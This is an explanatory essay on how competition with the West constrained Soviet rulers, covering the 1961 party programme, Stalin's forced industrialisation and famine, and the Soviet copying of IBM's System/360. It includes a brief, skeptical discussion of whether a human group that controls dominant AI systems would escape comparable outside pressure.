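# Competition with the capitalist West as an outside constraint on Soviet rule

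## How a rival state can limit rulers who face no election

External discipline is pressure on rulers that comes from rival states rather than from their own citizens or institutions. An elected government faces most of its pressure at home, from voters who can remove it and courts that can overrule it. Rulers who have done away with free elections and independent courts may still face pressure from a richer or better-armed foreign power. The Soviet Union is a long and well-documented case. The Communist Party governed it from its founding in 1922 until 1991, and for much of that time the party's leaders measured their performance against the capitalist West, above all the United States.

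### Soviet rule and the promise of 1961

The Bolsheviks, Vladimir Lenin's revolutionary party, seized power in Russia in 1917 and within a few years had suppressed every other party. They later renamed themselves the Communist Party of the Soviet Union. Soviet citizens still voted, but the ballot listed only one approved candidate for each seat, and the press and the courts answered to the party. *Building communism by numbers*, a history of the party's long-range programmes by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, describes how the party's Central Committee chose the country's direction and the formal state (ministries, planning agencies, courts) carried it out.

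The party's monopoly extended to the economy. The state owned the factories, and Gosplan, the central planning agency, set their targets. In this command economy, state plans rather than markets decided what factories made and who received it. A factory that made bad shoes kept its customers because they had nowhere else to buy shoes. The political and economic competitors that the party could not close down were mostly foreign.

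The best-known form of that competition was the Cold War, which began in the late 1940s and brought four decades of hostility between an American-led and a Soviet-led alliance. Both sides acquired nuclear weapons, and their leaders avoided direct war and competed through arms, client states and economic growth. According to *Reforming The Cold War State*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation on Soviet economic thought, Joseph Stalin, who ruled until 1953, envisioned a military and industrial contest, while his successor Nikita Khrushchev spoke of a peaceful contest between two social and economic systems.

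In October 1961 the party's 22nd Congress adopted a new programme, only the third since 1903, in which the leadership promised to pass the United States in output per head by 1970 and to have built communism "in the main" by 1980. In party doctrine, communism was the final stage of history, a classless society so productive that people take according to their needs. Sandle (2005), in *Drafting the Third Party Programme*, calls the programme the most high-profile ideological statement of the post-Stalin era. In his speeches to the congress, translated in Khrushchov (1963), *Communism—Peace and Happiness for the Peoples*, Khrushchev told the delegates that scientific estimates supported the twenty-year term, and that by the end of it Soviet people would have the highest standard of living in the world.

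About a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians worked on the Communist Party's 1961 program at a sanatorium outside Moscow. The planning papers behind it set targets for individual foods. Meat consumption was to rise from about 32 kg a person in 1958 to 85 kg by 1975, and fruit from 10 kg to 106 kg by 1980. When Khrushchev received the manuscript in April 1961, he dictated forty-six pages of revisions. He warned his colleagues against promises they could not keep, but insisted that the program promise to overtake America by 1970.

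Soviet output remained far below American output. The CIA memorandum *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961) put Soviet industrial output at about 42 percent of the American level at the end of 1960. If the Soviet plan succeeded in full and American industry grew by 4.5 percent a year, Soviet industry would reach roughly two-thirds of the American level by 1970. Output per head was further behind still, because the Soviet Union had the larger population. Time's *Communists*, a magazine report on the programme, remarked that some of its rosiest goals, such as supermarkets, had long been ordinary in capitalist countries. By a later CIA estimate, Soviet gross national product peaked at 57 percent of the American level in 1970. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, add that many economists, including some at the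 CIA, think even this figure is much too high.

Soviet leaders needed no votes, and Fokin and colleagues argue that this is why they published a timetable they could so visibly miss. A party that never competes for office lacks the usual way of showing the public what it intends. A dated list of promises could fill that gap, because leaders could not easily revise it without admitting failure. Economists call such a device a credible commitment.

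This reading is perhaps generous. The CIA analysts summed up the programme's economics as "more of the same", a drive for heavy industry and military power in which the consumer's share of output would fall below the 60 percent of 1961. Both accounts can be right, since the leadership pledged refrigerators while budgeting for steel. When the target dates of 1970 and 1980 passed, Soviet citizens could not vote anyone out over the missed targets. According to Fokin and colleagues, the targets did constrain later reformers, who found it hard to retreat from promised welfare once growth had slowed in the 1970s.

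### Survival, benchmarks and comparison

A state that falls too far behind a hostile one risks defeat, or having to give in to threats. Survival pressure is the need to keep up in order to avoid this. In 1961 Khrushchov complained to the party congress that the imperialist countries forced the Soviet Union to spend on defence, and that its economy would have grown even faster without that burden. The complaint gave him foreigners to blame for any shortfall, but the pressure was real. A government with powerful enemies cannot choose its military budget freely, however firmly it controls its own people.

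The definition does not imply that survival pressure makes rule gentler. In 1938 Stalin read a draft programme by Dmitry Manuilsky, an official of the Communist International (the Moscow-led association of the world's communist parties). The draft included the Marxist prediction that the state would one day wither away, and Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" twice in the margin. Fokin and colleagues think he meant that, with a great war looming, the country could not do without armed force and state coercion.

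Benchmark pressure is the evidence of failure that rulers get when a rival does better at the same task, and it works without any threat. Rulers of a one-party state learn little from their own institutions, because subordinates report success and prices fixed by planners reveal hardly anything about what people want. American results gave Soviet rulers evidence from outside that chain of command.

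In 1958 Anushavan Arzumanyan, who directed a Moscow institute for the study of the world economy, sent Leonid Brezhnev, then the party secretary in charge of economic questions, a list of goods on which to compare the Soviet Union and the United States, ranging from footwear and televisions to eggs and fruit. He argued that planners should compare Soviet consumption with that of the American working class rather than the American average, which included the luxuries of the rich. There is an egalitarian case for that adjustment, but it also made the target easier to reach, as rulers can do when they choose their own standard of comparison.

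Soviet leaders had less room than most to discount signs of relative decline. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that during the Cold War the Soviet elite had a single "reference group", the United States. Britain, in its decline before 1914, had faced several rising powers and could hope that they would use their gains against one another. Official Soviet figures greatly overstated output, but they also showed a steeper fall in growth rates than the CIA's estimates did. Anyone in Moscow who believed the official figures and projected them forward had more reason for gloom than a reader of the Western ones.

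Citizen comparison is the discontent or emigration that follows when citizens see that people live better abroad. It counts as external discipline, even though the unhappy people are the ruler's own citizens, because the cause is foreign. The same housing and queues cause less trouble when people have no better-off country to compare their own with.

Soviet officials understood early that people would compare living standards in the two systems, and at first they hoped this would help them. Manuilsky expected that as Soviet wages and housing improved, workers abroad would compare their own conditions and turn against their capitalist rulers. By the summer of 1961, however, millions of East Germans had left for the West. On 30 July that year, the party printed its draft programme in the newspapers and opened six weeks of national discussion; by its own count, almost 44 million people attended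 meetings about the abundance the programme promised. On 13 August, while those meetings were still under way, East Germany, a Soviet ally, sealed the border in Berlin with Khrushchev's consent.

Sealing a border is one form of closure, which means keeping citizens from foreign travel, media and contacts so that they cannot compare their country with others. Soviet citizens needed official permission to go abroad, and for long periods the authorities jammed foreign radio stations. Closure addresses only comparison by citizens. It does not reduce the threat from foreign missiles or stop leaders from making the comparison themselves, although it may leave them worse informed, because engineers and planners who never travel have less to report.

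Foreign countries differ in the pressures they can exert. A peer rival is a power strong enough to defeat, outproduce or credibly outshine the ruler's state, and some of these are much harder than others. West Germany could not have defeated the Soviet Union and had a smaller economy, but its shops outshone Soviet ones. Only the United States and its allies together could do all three throughout the Cold War.

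### Imports and copying

Soviet rulers also needed the West as a supplier. The programme called for chemical output in 1980 to be seventeen times that of 1960, and the CIA analysts thought this target relied, without saying so, on equipment from Western Europe. The Soviet government bought large amounts of foreign grain from the 1960s and borrowed from Western banks in the 1970s.

Dependence on imports gives the seller influence over the buyer, but the seller need not be a rival or a strong state. When the United States cut its grain sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Argentina sold the Soviet government grain instead. A country that buys nothing from its enemy can still face strong survival pressure. So a ruler might have no peer rival and still depend on another country for food or computer chips.

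The West was also a source of designs. Fokin and colleagues write that much of the technical progress in the Soviet civilian economy came from imitating, importing or taking apart foreign products, because routine work met the plan more readily than risky innovation did. A planner could see from an American machine that he was behind, and an engineer could learn from the same machine how to catch up, but the effects on rulers are nearly opposite. Benchmark pressure makes the existing system harder to defend, while copying makes it easier to keep, because it lets an economy that invents little follow one that invents a lot. If a ruler's rivals vanished, the loss of pressure might let bad rule last longer, and the loss of designs would probably make the country poorer.

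### The argument about AI

According to one argument about artificial intelligence, Soviet rulers faced no election, but rivalry with the West constrained them. The argument compares them with an AI controller, meaning the person, group, company or state that commands the most capable AI systems. If an AI controller used those systems to dominate everyone else, it would have no peer rival and so would lack even that constraint. If its rule were bad, the result could be lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time.

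Soviet rulers faced no real election, and they almost certainly felt the rivalry with the West, since much of their 1961 programme measured Soviet goals against the United States. Whether the rivalry constrained them is harder to establish. A leader can respond to such pressure by closing the country off, ruling more harshly, or giving a speech. The argument holds only if rivalry changed what Soviet rulers did in ways that left people better off or made the regime easier to end. Theorists have modelled when rulers accept reforms that might lead them to lose power, and scholars still dispute whether material pressure or new ideas did more to bring about the Soviet retreat of the late 1980s.

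The claims about AI are conjecture, because no such controller exists. The claim that a controller who dominates everyone has no peer rival is true almost by definition, so it adds little. It is uncertain whether anyone could reach that position and how complete their dominance would be. A controller that no army could defeat might still share the world with places where people lived better, and its subjects might know it. The pressure from citizens comparing their lives with those elsewhere would then outlast the pressure to survive against rivals, unless the controller closed off its society or took those places over.

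The Soviet Union always had strong rivals, so its history cannot directly show what its rulers would have done if nobody abroad could threaten or outshine them. But the pressure varied across decades and industries, and some people under communist rule could see the West while others living under the same laws could not. If rulers behaved no differently where the pressure was weak, the Soviet record would not support the argument that foreign rivals constrained them, whatever one expects of AI.

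## Stalin's drive to catch up, 1927 to 1941

Between 1927 and 1941 Soviet leaders felt as threatened from abroad as at any time before the Cold War, and their rule became far more violent. Stalin said openly that foreign enemies made harsh measures necessary, but historians still argue about how far he believed it.

### The war scare of 1927

In April 1927 raiders in Peking took compromising documents from the Soviet embassy. On 12 May British police searched the Soviet trade offices in London, and two weeks later Britain broke off diplomatic relations. Józef Piłsudski, whose army had beaten the Red Army outside Warsaw in 1920, had seized power in Poland in 1926. In July Stalin (1927) wrote of a "real and actual threat of a new war", in particular a war against the Soviet Union.

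Using Soviet diplomatic, party and secret police archives, Whitewood (2019), in *In the Shadow of the War*, finds no credible military danger from Poland in the 1920s. Soviet leaders believed there was one partly because their doctrine held that the capitalist powers were bent on destroying them. They had also misread their 1920 defeat by Poland as a British and French operation that used Poland as a pawn, and they knew that their hold on Ukraine was weak.

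In 1921 Georgy Chicherin, who ran foreign affairs, told the leadership that there was no threat of a new war with Poland, and military intelligence thought the Poles could not attack without major help from stronger countries. The secret police nevertheless kept sending the leadership alarming reports of plots. They compiled large files on the Polish Military Organisation, a sabotage network that had long ceased to exist. The police probably had reasons to exaggerate enemies similar to those that tend to make officials in one-party states exaggerate harvests.

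The scare also damaged relations between the party and the peasants, who made up most of the population. According to *The 1927 Soviet War Scare*, peasants in the early 1920s had looked for a compromise with the regime because they thought they were the weaker side. In 1927 rumours of war came with threats of peasant risings against the communists, so foreign enemies and discontented peasants began to look like parts of the same danger. Velikanova (2013) places that year's campaign of mass repression within a practice of punishment outside the courts that began before the scare and outlasted it, so the scare gave the police an occasion to use methods they already had.

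### From cheap grain to collective farms

Under the New Economic Policy (NEP), which Lenin introduced in 1921, peasants worked their own plots and sold their surplus on the market. Late in 1927 they sold the state much less grain than it expected. The harvest was average, according to the encyclopedia entry *Grain Crisis of 1928*, but the government had lowered the price it paid to save money for industry, and the war scare had led people to hoard food. Some historians think a better price would have persuaded peasants to sell. Others blame a deeper shortage, since the country had to feed over 20 million more people than the tsarist empire had.

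In *Stalin on the Grain Crisis*, Stalin argued that the crisis arose because the country grew as much grain as before the First World War but only half as much reached the market. He rejected the remedy of letting the kulaks, the richer peasants, expand their farms. That winter he travelled to the Urals and western Siberia and took grain by force while some of his colleagues were still trying persuasion.

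New factories needed machinery, much of it foreign, and grain exports helped to pay for it. Factory workers also needed bread. If the state paid peasants well for all this grain, it would have less to invest, and if it paid them badly, they would keep the grain. A government with decades to spare could have accepted slower growth, but the aim of catching up with the capitalist West gave Stalin's government a reason not to wait. In November 1928 Stalin told the party that the question of a fast pace would be less acute if countries such as Germany and France were also under communist rule, because capitalist encirclement would then be a lesser danger.

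From 1929, collectivisation made it easier for the state to take the grain. Officials merged household plots into large collective farms that had to deliver fixed quantities at prices the state set. They also deported peasants they classed as kulaks. *New Russian Economic History*, a survey of recent research by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), puts the number deported at about 2.5 million over the whole of Stalin's rule.

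The best-known argument for speed is *The Tasks of Business Executives* (Stalin, 1931), a speech given on 4 February to a conference of 728 delegates, including factory directors and engineers. Industry had grown by 25 percent in 1930, short of the planned 31 to 32 percent, and Stalin now wanted 45 percent in a single year. When asked whether the pace could slacken, he answered that "those who fall behind get beaten", and listed the foreigners who had beaten old Russia, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese barons. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries," he said. He gave the country ten years to catch up and warned, "Either we do it, or we shall go under."

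Stalin argued that the Soviet Union had to catch up to survive. He had few other arguments for urgency, because the Great Depression had begun and, as he pointed out himself, no capitalist country had raised its production in 1930. He also cited a duty to the world's workers to show that socialism succeeded, and he ranked it above the duty to Soviet workers and peasants. He did not mention better food or housing for the people doing the building.

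Investment followed the same priorities. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, Allen (2005) summarises his estimate, from his book *Farm to Factory*, that the share of producer goods (machinery, steel and the like) used to make more producer goods rose from 7 percent in the 1920s to 23 percent in the mid-1930s. Steelworks and machine shops could also supply an arms industry, whose demands on the economy grew through the 1930s and became a permanent defence burden after 1945.

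### Famine, food and output

Historians' estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 run from 5 million to 10.8 million. Zhuravskaya and colleagues use the midpoint, 7.9 million. Ukraine lost the most people, and Ukrainians call the famine the Holodomor. Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. Allen calculates that the country had about 2,022 calories per person per day in 1932, almost the same as in 1929, when nobody reported a famine. If he is right, people starved because of how the state distributed food.

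Foreign danger may have contributed to the famine. Japan invaded Manchuria, on the Soviet border, in autumn 1931, and the following spring Karl Radek, a prominent Soviet journalist, spoke to British diplomats about the threat of war in the Far East. *Stalin, Grain Stocks and the Famine of 1932-1933* recounts how Western observers at the time suspected the government of making the famine worse by stockpiling grain. The size of the stocks is disputed, but there is firmer evidence of how Stalin interpreted the crisis. In August 1932 he warned his ally Lazar Kaganovich that the Soviet Union might lose Ukraine to Poland, and blamed Polish agents inside the Ukrainian party for exploiting discontent over collectivisation. Whitewood's archival work shows that these agents were largely imaginary. Stalin also treated hungry people as an enemy force, writing to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that grain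 growers were waging war on Soviet power.

The effect on living standards is harder to establish. In the 1960s Abram Bergson and Janet Chapman found that consumption per head fell after 1928 and took about twenty years to recover. Allen estimates that it rose by about a quarter by the late 1930s, and that daily calories rose from 2,500 to 2,900. He agrees that real wages fell in most urban jobs, but argues that millions of peasants moved to towns, where even a reduced wage bought more than they had consumed in the village. R. W. Davies and colleagues object that Allen calculated food consumption as what remained of the harvest after other uses, although Soviet household surveys had measured it directly. Other work using those surveys finds some decline in calories. Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude that living standards rose modestly at best.

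By Allen's figures, Soviet gross domestic product (GDP) grew about 5 percent a year between 1928 and 1939, from 200.9 billion to 344.9 billion roubles at 1937 prices.

### Whether growth required the violence

A real foreign threat would partly explain these methods if the Soviet Union could not have industrialised without them. Allen tested whether they were necessary by simulating the Soviet economy with fifty equations. He changed the rules for farms, firms and investment and compared the GDP that each version reached by 1939.

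| Version of the economy | GDP in 1939 (billion 1937 roubles) |
|---|---|
| Profit-seeking firms, investment pattern of the 1920s | 240.6 |
| Profit-seeking firms, heavy-industry investment | 290.3 |
| NEP farming, firms with output targets, heavy-industry investment | 348.3 |
| Collective farms, firms with output targets, heavy-industry investment | 364.6 |
| Actual economy | 344.9 |

Most of the gain comes from investing in heavy industry and from giving firms output targets with "soft" budgets, meaning the state covered their losses and they could keep hiring. Collectivisation adds 5 percent, because it drove people off the land and into factories faster. At every lower rate of heavy investment that Allen tried, the economy with NEP farming did better than the collectivised one, and it also had higher consumption per head.

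Even the 5 percent is doubtful. The simulation closest to the real economy overshoots actual GDP by 19.7 billion roubles, which is more than the supposed 16.3 billion benefit of collectivisation. The model is therefore not accurate enough to show whether collectivisation helped at all.

In the Broadstreet interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Sergei Guriev criticises Allen for fixing some important quantities by hand, such as the rate of migration from village to town. A newer kind of model calculates these quantities from the rest of the economy. Guriev and three colleagues built such a model, fitted it to the years 1885 to 1913 and projected the tsarist economy forward. Stalin's economy did only slightly better than that projection, because productivity fell within both farming and industry even as labour moved to the more productive sector. They find that Russia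 would have done much better with Japan's policies. Reviewers have also questioned Allen's assumption that farm output would have grown steadily without collectivisation. Under that assumption, farm output in 1939 is 16 percent higher in his simulated NEP economy than in the collectivised one.

Guriev says that he and Allen agree that a continued NEP would have substantially outperformed the real economy. Allen's table does not show that, since his NEP economy finishes about 1 percent above the actual figure. Guriev's own result depends on how fast productivity would have grown. At the tsarist rate of 0.5 percent a year, Stalin's economy overtakes the NEP by the end of the 1930s, and at the Japanese rate of 2 percent it never comes close. (Guriev is also one of the three authors of the survey that reports this debate, so the survey is not a neutral referee.)

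Neither side finds that collectivisation did much for the economy, let alone enough to justify millions of deaths. But GDP doesn't measure how many tanks a country can build, and Stalin wanted heavy industry by a deadline. Allen's NEP economy keeps pace only if peasants go on selling grain while the state puts its resources into steel and offers them little to buy. They might have refused, as they did in 1927, and then the government would have had to pay them more and build more slowly. The growth models cannot settle whether that would have been fast enough.

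### Fear or pretext

The Russian historian Leonid Nezhinskii argued that, since nobody was about to invade around 1930, Stalin must have invented the threat for his own political ends. The threat certainly helped him discredit colleagues who wanted to go more slowly, and it cast suspicion on engineers. In the 1931 speech, Stalin blamed industrial failures partly on "wreckers" tempted by offers from enemies abroad.

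Stalin's private papers suggest that he believed in the danger of war. In September 1930 he wrote to his close ally Vyacheslav Molotov about a possible invasion by Poland and a coalition of hostile states. In 1932, when secret police officers in the Far East sent saboteurs into Manchuria without permission and one operation was exposed, he demanded severe punishment for those who had approved it. If he had made up the danger of war, he would have had less reason to worry about provoking Japan. Davies and Harris, who compared what Stalin read from week to week with the decisions he took, describe a leader who often misperceived the outside world. The historian Hiroaki Kuromiya distrusts this kind of evidence. Reviewing James Harris's book *The Great Fear*, Kuromiya (2017) called it an uncritical reading of the archives that ended in an apologia for Stalin.

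Judging by the letters, Soviet leaders' fear was probably sincere, at least in the early 1930s. But much of it came from what Stalin's party had done and believed. Its leaders expected every capitalist state to attack them and relied on a police force whose existence depended on finding plots, so they would have felt threatened by almost any neighbour. Sincere fear of Poland might explain why they built more artillery, but it does not explain their choice of victims, such as peasants deported for owning too many cows.

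The danger was real by the late 1930s, when Germany was rearming and Japan had an army on the Soviet border. Stalin's government executed about 765,000 people on political charges in 1937 and 1938, according to figures that Zhuravskaya and colleagues accept. Kuromiya's *Stalin's Great Terror and Espionage* interprets the killing as preparation for a showdown with Germany, Poland and Japan. Warfare History Network quotes Stalin as saying that there would be spies and wreckers at home as long as capitalist encirclement existed. By that reasoning, repression had to continue as long as the Soviet Union had capitalist rivals. Ordinary workers were also punished. Edicts from 1940 allowed the state to imprison people for changing jobs without permission, and under these and the wartime decrees that followed, courts sentenced over 13 million people to fines or compulsory labour.

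Germany invaded in June 1941, ten years and four months after Stalin gave the country ten years to catch up with the advanced economies. The Soviet Union won the war, partly with weapons from the factories of the 1930s, but lost about 26.5 million people. Stalin's admirers treat this as proof that he was right, though Hitler was not yet in power when Stalin set the deadline, and the executions of the late 1930s had deprived the army of many experienced officers.

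Rivalry with the West made Stalin attend to certain failures. He publicly admitted that industry had missed its target, and he told managers who merely signed papers to learn how their factories worked. Rivalry put no comparable pressure on him to treat people better, because as long as the grain arrived, hunger in the villages did not weaken the state in any way he feared.

Foreign pressure had earlier had the opposite effect on the party. Whitewood accepts that the lost war of 1920 moderated its policy in the short term, adding to the reasons for the NEP and for a more pragmatic approach to trade. Output per head in 1921 was 63 percent below its 1913 level, and there was little left to seize. The party probably made concessions because it could not then get more out of the peasants by force, as it could by 1929.

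## Computers and electronics: copying IBM and falling behind

Steel suited a command economy fairly well, because planners could set a tonnage and count the output, but computers suited it badly. Designs went out of date within a few years, each machine needed parts from many industries, and even a computer delivered on time was useless without programs. Soviet leaders knew by the mid-1960s that they were falling behind the United States in computing, and they responded mainly by copying American machines.

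### Soviet designs before 1967

The first Soviet computers were original designs. According to Hackaday's *A Look Back at the USSR Computer Industry* (2022), many people in the Soviet Union dismissed news of ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, as propaganda. But Sergei Lebedev, an engineer working in Ukraine, thought computing had a future. Around 1951 he built a machine with 6,000 vacuum tubes that performed 250,000 calculations for artillery tables in about two and a half hours.

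Lebedev later designed the BESM-6, which passed its state tests in 1967. An editor's note to Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* ranks it among the best computers in the world at the time. But factories sold only 454 between 1967 and 1983, and the machine could not run most programs written for other computers. This was a general problem, since institutes in Moscow, Minsk, Penza and Yerevan each had their own designs, and a program for one usually had to be rewritten for another.

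V. K. Levin, an engineer who worked on one of these designs, says in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that designers in 1966 thought their current machines would remain useful for a long time. Customers praised computers in general terms, he says, but few could name a problem of their own that urgently needed one. The industry therefore had little reason of its own to change.

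Comparison with foreign countries alarmed Soviet leaders. In *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026) conclude from declassified party and government files that the leadership had a fairly full and accurate picture of how far behind the country was. The files include letters from scientists and information from Soviet embassies in the United States, Japan and France. By 1967, according to Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) in *How IBM Won*, leaders accepted that their earlier efforts to speed up computer production had failed and that the gap was still growing. This benchmark pressure reached them even though officials usually reported success.

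### The decree of 30 December 1967

Officials considered three ways to catch up: putting all available resources into Soviet designs, buying the latest foreign machines and copying them, or buying licences, which would bring documentation, production equipment and software as well as the right to build the machines. They favoured licences as the cheapest and quickest option, and the Ministry of Radio Industry, which made most of the large computers, persuaded the leadership to agree.

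On 30 December 1967 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, issued decree No. 1180-420. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, follows the historian Anne Fitzpatrick in calling it the "make-or-take" decision, and argues that it took resources away from Soviet computing research and tied the industry to its adversaries. Bodrova and colleagues, who read the decree, found no plan to end Soviet production. It provided for 24,300 computers by 1975, 40 new factories and the reconstruction of 56 old ones, and it instructed planners to spend foreign currency on foreign machines and licences. Soviet designs did lose ground to IBM-style machines in the 1970s, but the decree's drafters had wanted to expand domestic production as well as foreign purchases.

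Choosing a model to follow took longer. Holland (1974), in *[Soviet Cybernetics Review], Vol. 4, No. 3*, a journal of the American research institute RAND, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked a decision to imitate IBM about ten years earlier. The official history put the decision in December 1969. Levin's account helps explain the difference. His team had based its pilot project on IBM's System/360 by the summer of 1967, but higher officials kept arguing for British or German machines for another two years.

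Until the end of 1969 the government explored buying licences from ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany. Both asked less than IBM would have, but the foreign currency was not available in time, and political quarrels made any deal with the West unreliable. An American embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market. Officials had preferred to buy a licence but ended up copying the System/360 without one.

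### What compatibility meant

Every computer has an instruction set, the list of basic operations its circuits can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Each operation has a numerical code, and a finished program is a sequence of these codes. If two computers have different instruction sets, a program for one won't run on the other. With the System/360, announced in 1964, IBM gave a range of machines, from small to large, the same instruction set, so a customer could move to a bigger model and keep its programs.

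Copying was also attractive because a Soviet machine with the same instruction set and data formats could in principle run anything written for the System/360. That included the operating system (the program that manages the machine) and the accounting and engineering programs that IBM and its customers had spent years writing. The Soviet machine's circuits could be quite different, as long as each instruction gave the same result. Soviet software was still at an early stage, so these programs were potentially much more valuable than the hardware.

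In January 1967 a commission under the academician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn concluded that engineers should copy the foreign prototype exactly. Many designers wanted to improve on it, but every improvement risked leaving the machine unable to run foreign software. Lebedev doubted that compatibility was worth having, because he thought small and large machines would solve different kinds of problem and nobody would need to move programs between them.

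The British and German machines under consideration used much the same ideas as IBM's. IBM's advantage was its documentation. It had to supply manuals to users all over the world, and Soviet bookshops already sold some of them in translation. CIA analysts judged in *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) that IBM's documents, both published and proprietary, helped Soviet engineers more than the IBM machines they obtained. The analysts thought avoiding risk was an even stronger motive for copying IBM, since its design had already succeeded commercially.

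The copies became the Unified System, known as ES from its Russian initials or as Ryad ("row"). Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project, and by 1971 about 10,000 developers were working on it, 6,000 of them in the Soviet Union.

### What the factories delivered

Bodrova and colleagues found that in 1968 the United States made 22 times as many computers as the Soviet Union and led it 65-fold in computing power. If both figures describe the same year's machines, the average American computer was about three times as powerful. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) gives a similar ratio of machines for 1970, with an estimated 800 Soviet computers to 16,000 American ones.

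Money ran short almost immediately. In June 1969 Ivan Serbin, head of the party's department for the defence industry, told the party secretary Dmitry Ustinov that the plan was in trouble. Funding had fallen to little more than a third of the planned level, and in 1968 builders had finished 90,000 square metres of factory space instead of 126,000. In 1971 the party secretary of Izmail, a port in southern Ukraine, asked about the calculator factory promised to his town and learned that it and five other plants would not go ahead for lack of money. Bodrova and colleagues think the cost of developing oil and gas fields in western Siberia and on the Mangyshlak peninsula was one reason for the shortage.

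Measured in roubles, Soviet factories exceeded the 1971 plan for computing equipment, producing 879.2 million roubles' worth, or 114.4 percent of the target. Much of the surplus came from parts that plants in the same ministry shipped to one another, and from small calculating machines beyond what the plan required. Factories made 450 of the popular Minsk-32 but delivered them with the minimum of attached equipment, because there were too few printers, storage units and other devices. They made five of the 20 planned units of the new R-20, the smallest Soviet model in the Unified System. The larger R-30 was not ready for the state commission to inspect.

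Some of the R-20s that did reach customers went unused. Six delivered to organisations of the instrument-making ministry in 1972 stood idle because they came without software, and nobody used another at the Academy of Sciences' space research institute. The R-20 also cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32, which was faster. An organisation that failed to install its computers on time got no target for them the following year, so it could then ignore them.

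Przhijalkovskiy, who later directed the project's main institute, remembers the Moscow exhibition of June 1973 as a clear demonstration of what the socialist countries could do together. Holland, writing in 1974, noted that the official unveiling in May 1973 attracted little fanfare and that very little of the equipment on display was working.

### Why the copies stayed behind

A country that copies computers has to wait until the original exists, and usually until it is on sale. IBM's System/360 reached customers in 1965, and its Soviet counterparts went into production in 1972. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370, and Soviet equivalents of that did not appear until the end of the 1970s. If copying each generation takes seven years, the country stays seven years behind. To close the gap, it has to copy each generation faster than the last or design something new.

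By the mid-1970s Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan were also bringing out machines compatible with the System/370, in much less than the seven years Soviet copying took. They had access to good components that Soviet designers lacked.

The Polish ES-1032 showed how much this mattered. The Unified System's models shared one architecture, so their performance differed largely because of their parts and how engineers put them together. Engineers in Wrocław built the ES-1032 with American chips from Texas Instruments, which performed about twice as well as the nearest Soviet chips, the 155 series. Przhijalkovskiy gives the following figures for the Polish machine and two Soviet ones.

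| | ES-1022 (Soviet) | ES-1032 (Polish) | ES-1033 (Soviet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development finished | 1975 | 1974 | 1976 |
| Operations per second | 80,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Cabinets for processor, memory and channels | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Power supply (kVA) | 25 | 23 | 40 |
| Floor space (square metres) | 108 | 80 | 120 |

The Soviet ES-1033 was slightly faster than the Polish computer, but it came out two years later and needed nearly twice the power. The Polish computer did not fully comply with the project's standards, and officials argued at the highest level before admitting it. Its admission spurred work on the two Soviet models. Przhijalkovskiy complains that officials did not learn from the Polish machine and kept debating architecture when the problem was the chips.

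Soviet chemical plants could not reliably make the plastic that sealed the chips, so many chips failed in use. Precision bearings and high-density magnetic tape were also scarce. The electronics ministry delivered chips to the computer builders six to eight months late. Designing a computer took at least three years, and its main parts were out of date by the time a customer received it. Designers of the R-20 used eight types of chip, and twenty more advanced types had appeared by the time production started.

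Compatible software also took longer than planners had hoped. A microprogram is a stored list of the small steps by which a particular circuit carries out each instruction. IBM had written its microprograms for its own circuits, so Soviet engineers had to write new ones. CIA analysts reported that Hungarians had tried and failed to run an IBM program on an R-20, while an East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system. Copying the operating systems took the Soviet bloc about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Young programmers found the work dull, and operators had to keep English dictionaries nearby because the commands were still in English.

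The Soviet armed forces caused further delays. They wanted every machine in the series to survive a shock of 15 times the force of gravity, which made civilian computers heavier and more expensive. They also forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, though such components had made the Polish machine better. A country expecting war has reasons for both rules, but they made it harder to build a good computer for a factory or a statistics office.

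Western governments added to the delay through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in which the United States and its allies agreed which goods to withhold from communist countries. According to Cappiello, the buyer of a computer they did release might have to accept limits on its power and location and report regularly on its use, and the manufacturer sometimes stationed staff beside it. The Soviet government hoped that its allies could buy what it could not, and IBM did sell computers to several of them. IBM representatives visited the Ministry of Radio Industry in 1975 and 1976 to discuss cooperation, but the US government never approved, and the talks ended in 1979 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

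The allies' access to Western goods could also hurt the project. In November 1971 A. S. Frolov, who directed its coordinating centre, wrote to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that IBM was offering Czechoslovakia reconditioned System/360 machines at a quarter of their original price. He also complained that the allies were putting Western chips into equipment meant for the Unified System, then selling much of that equipment abroad to pay for the chips.

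By CIA estimates, the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. In 1980 the agency forecast that in the late 1980s the bloc would still be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of fifteen years or more. Brooks and Wohlforth add that the Soviet Union was handicapped in the 1980s by having to make almost all its components within its own bloc, while Western and Japanese electronics firms were increasingly sharing research costs and spreading production across many countries.

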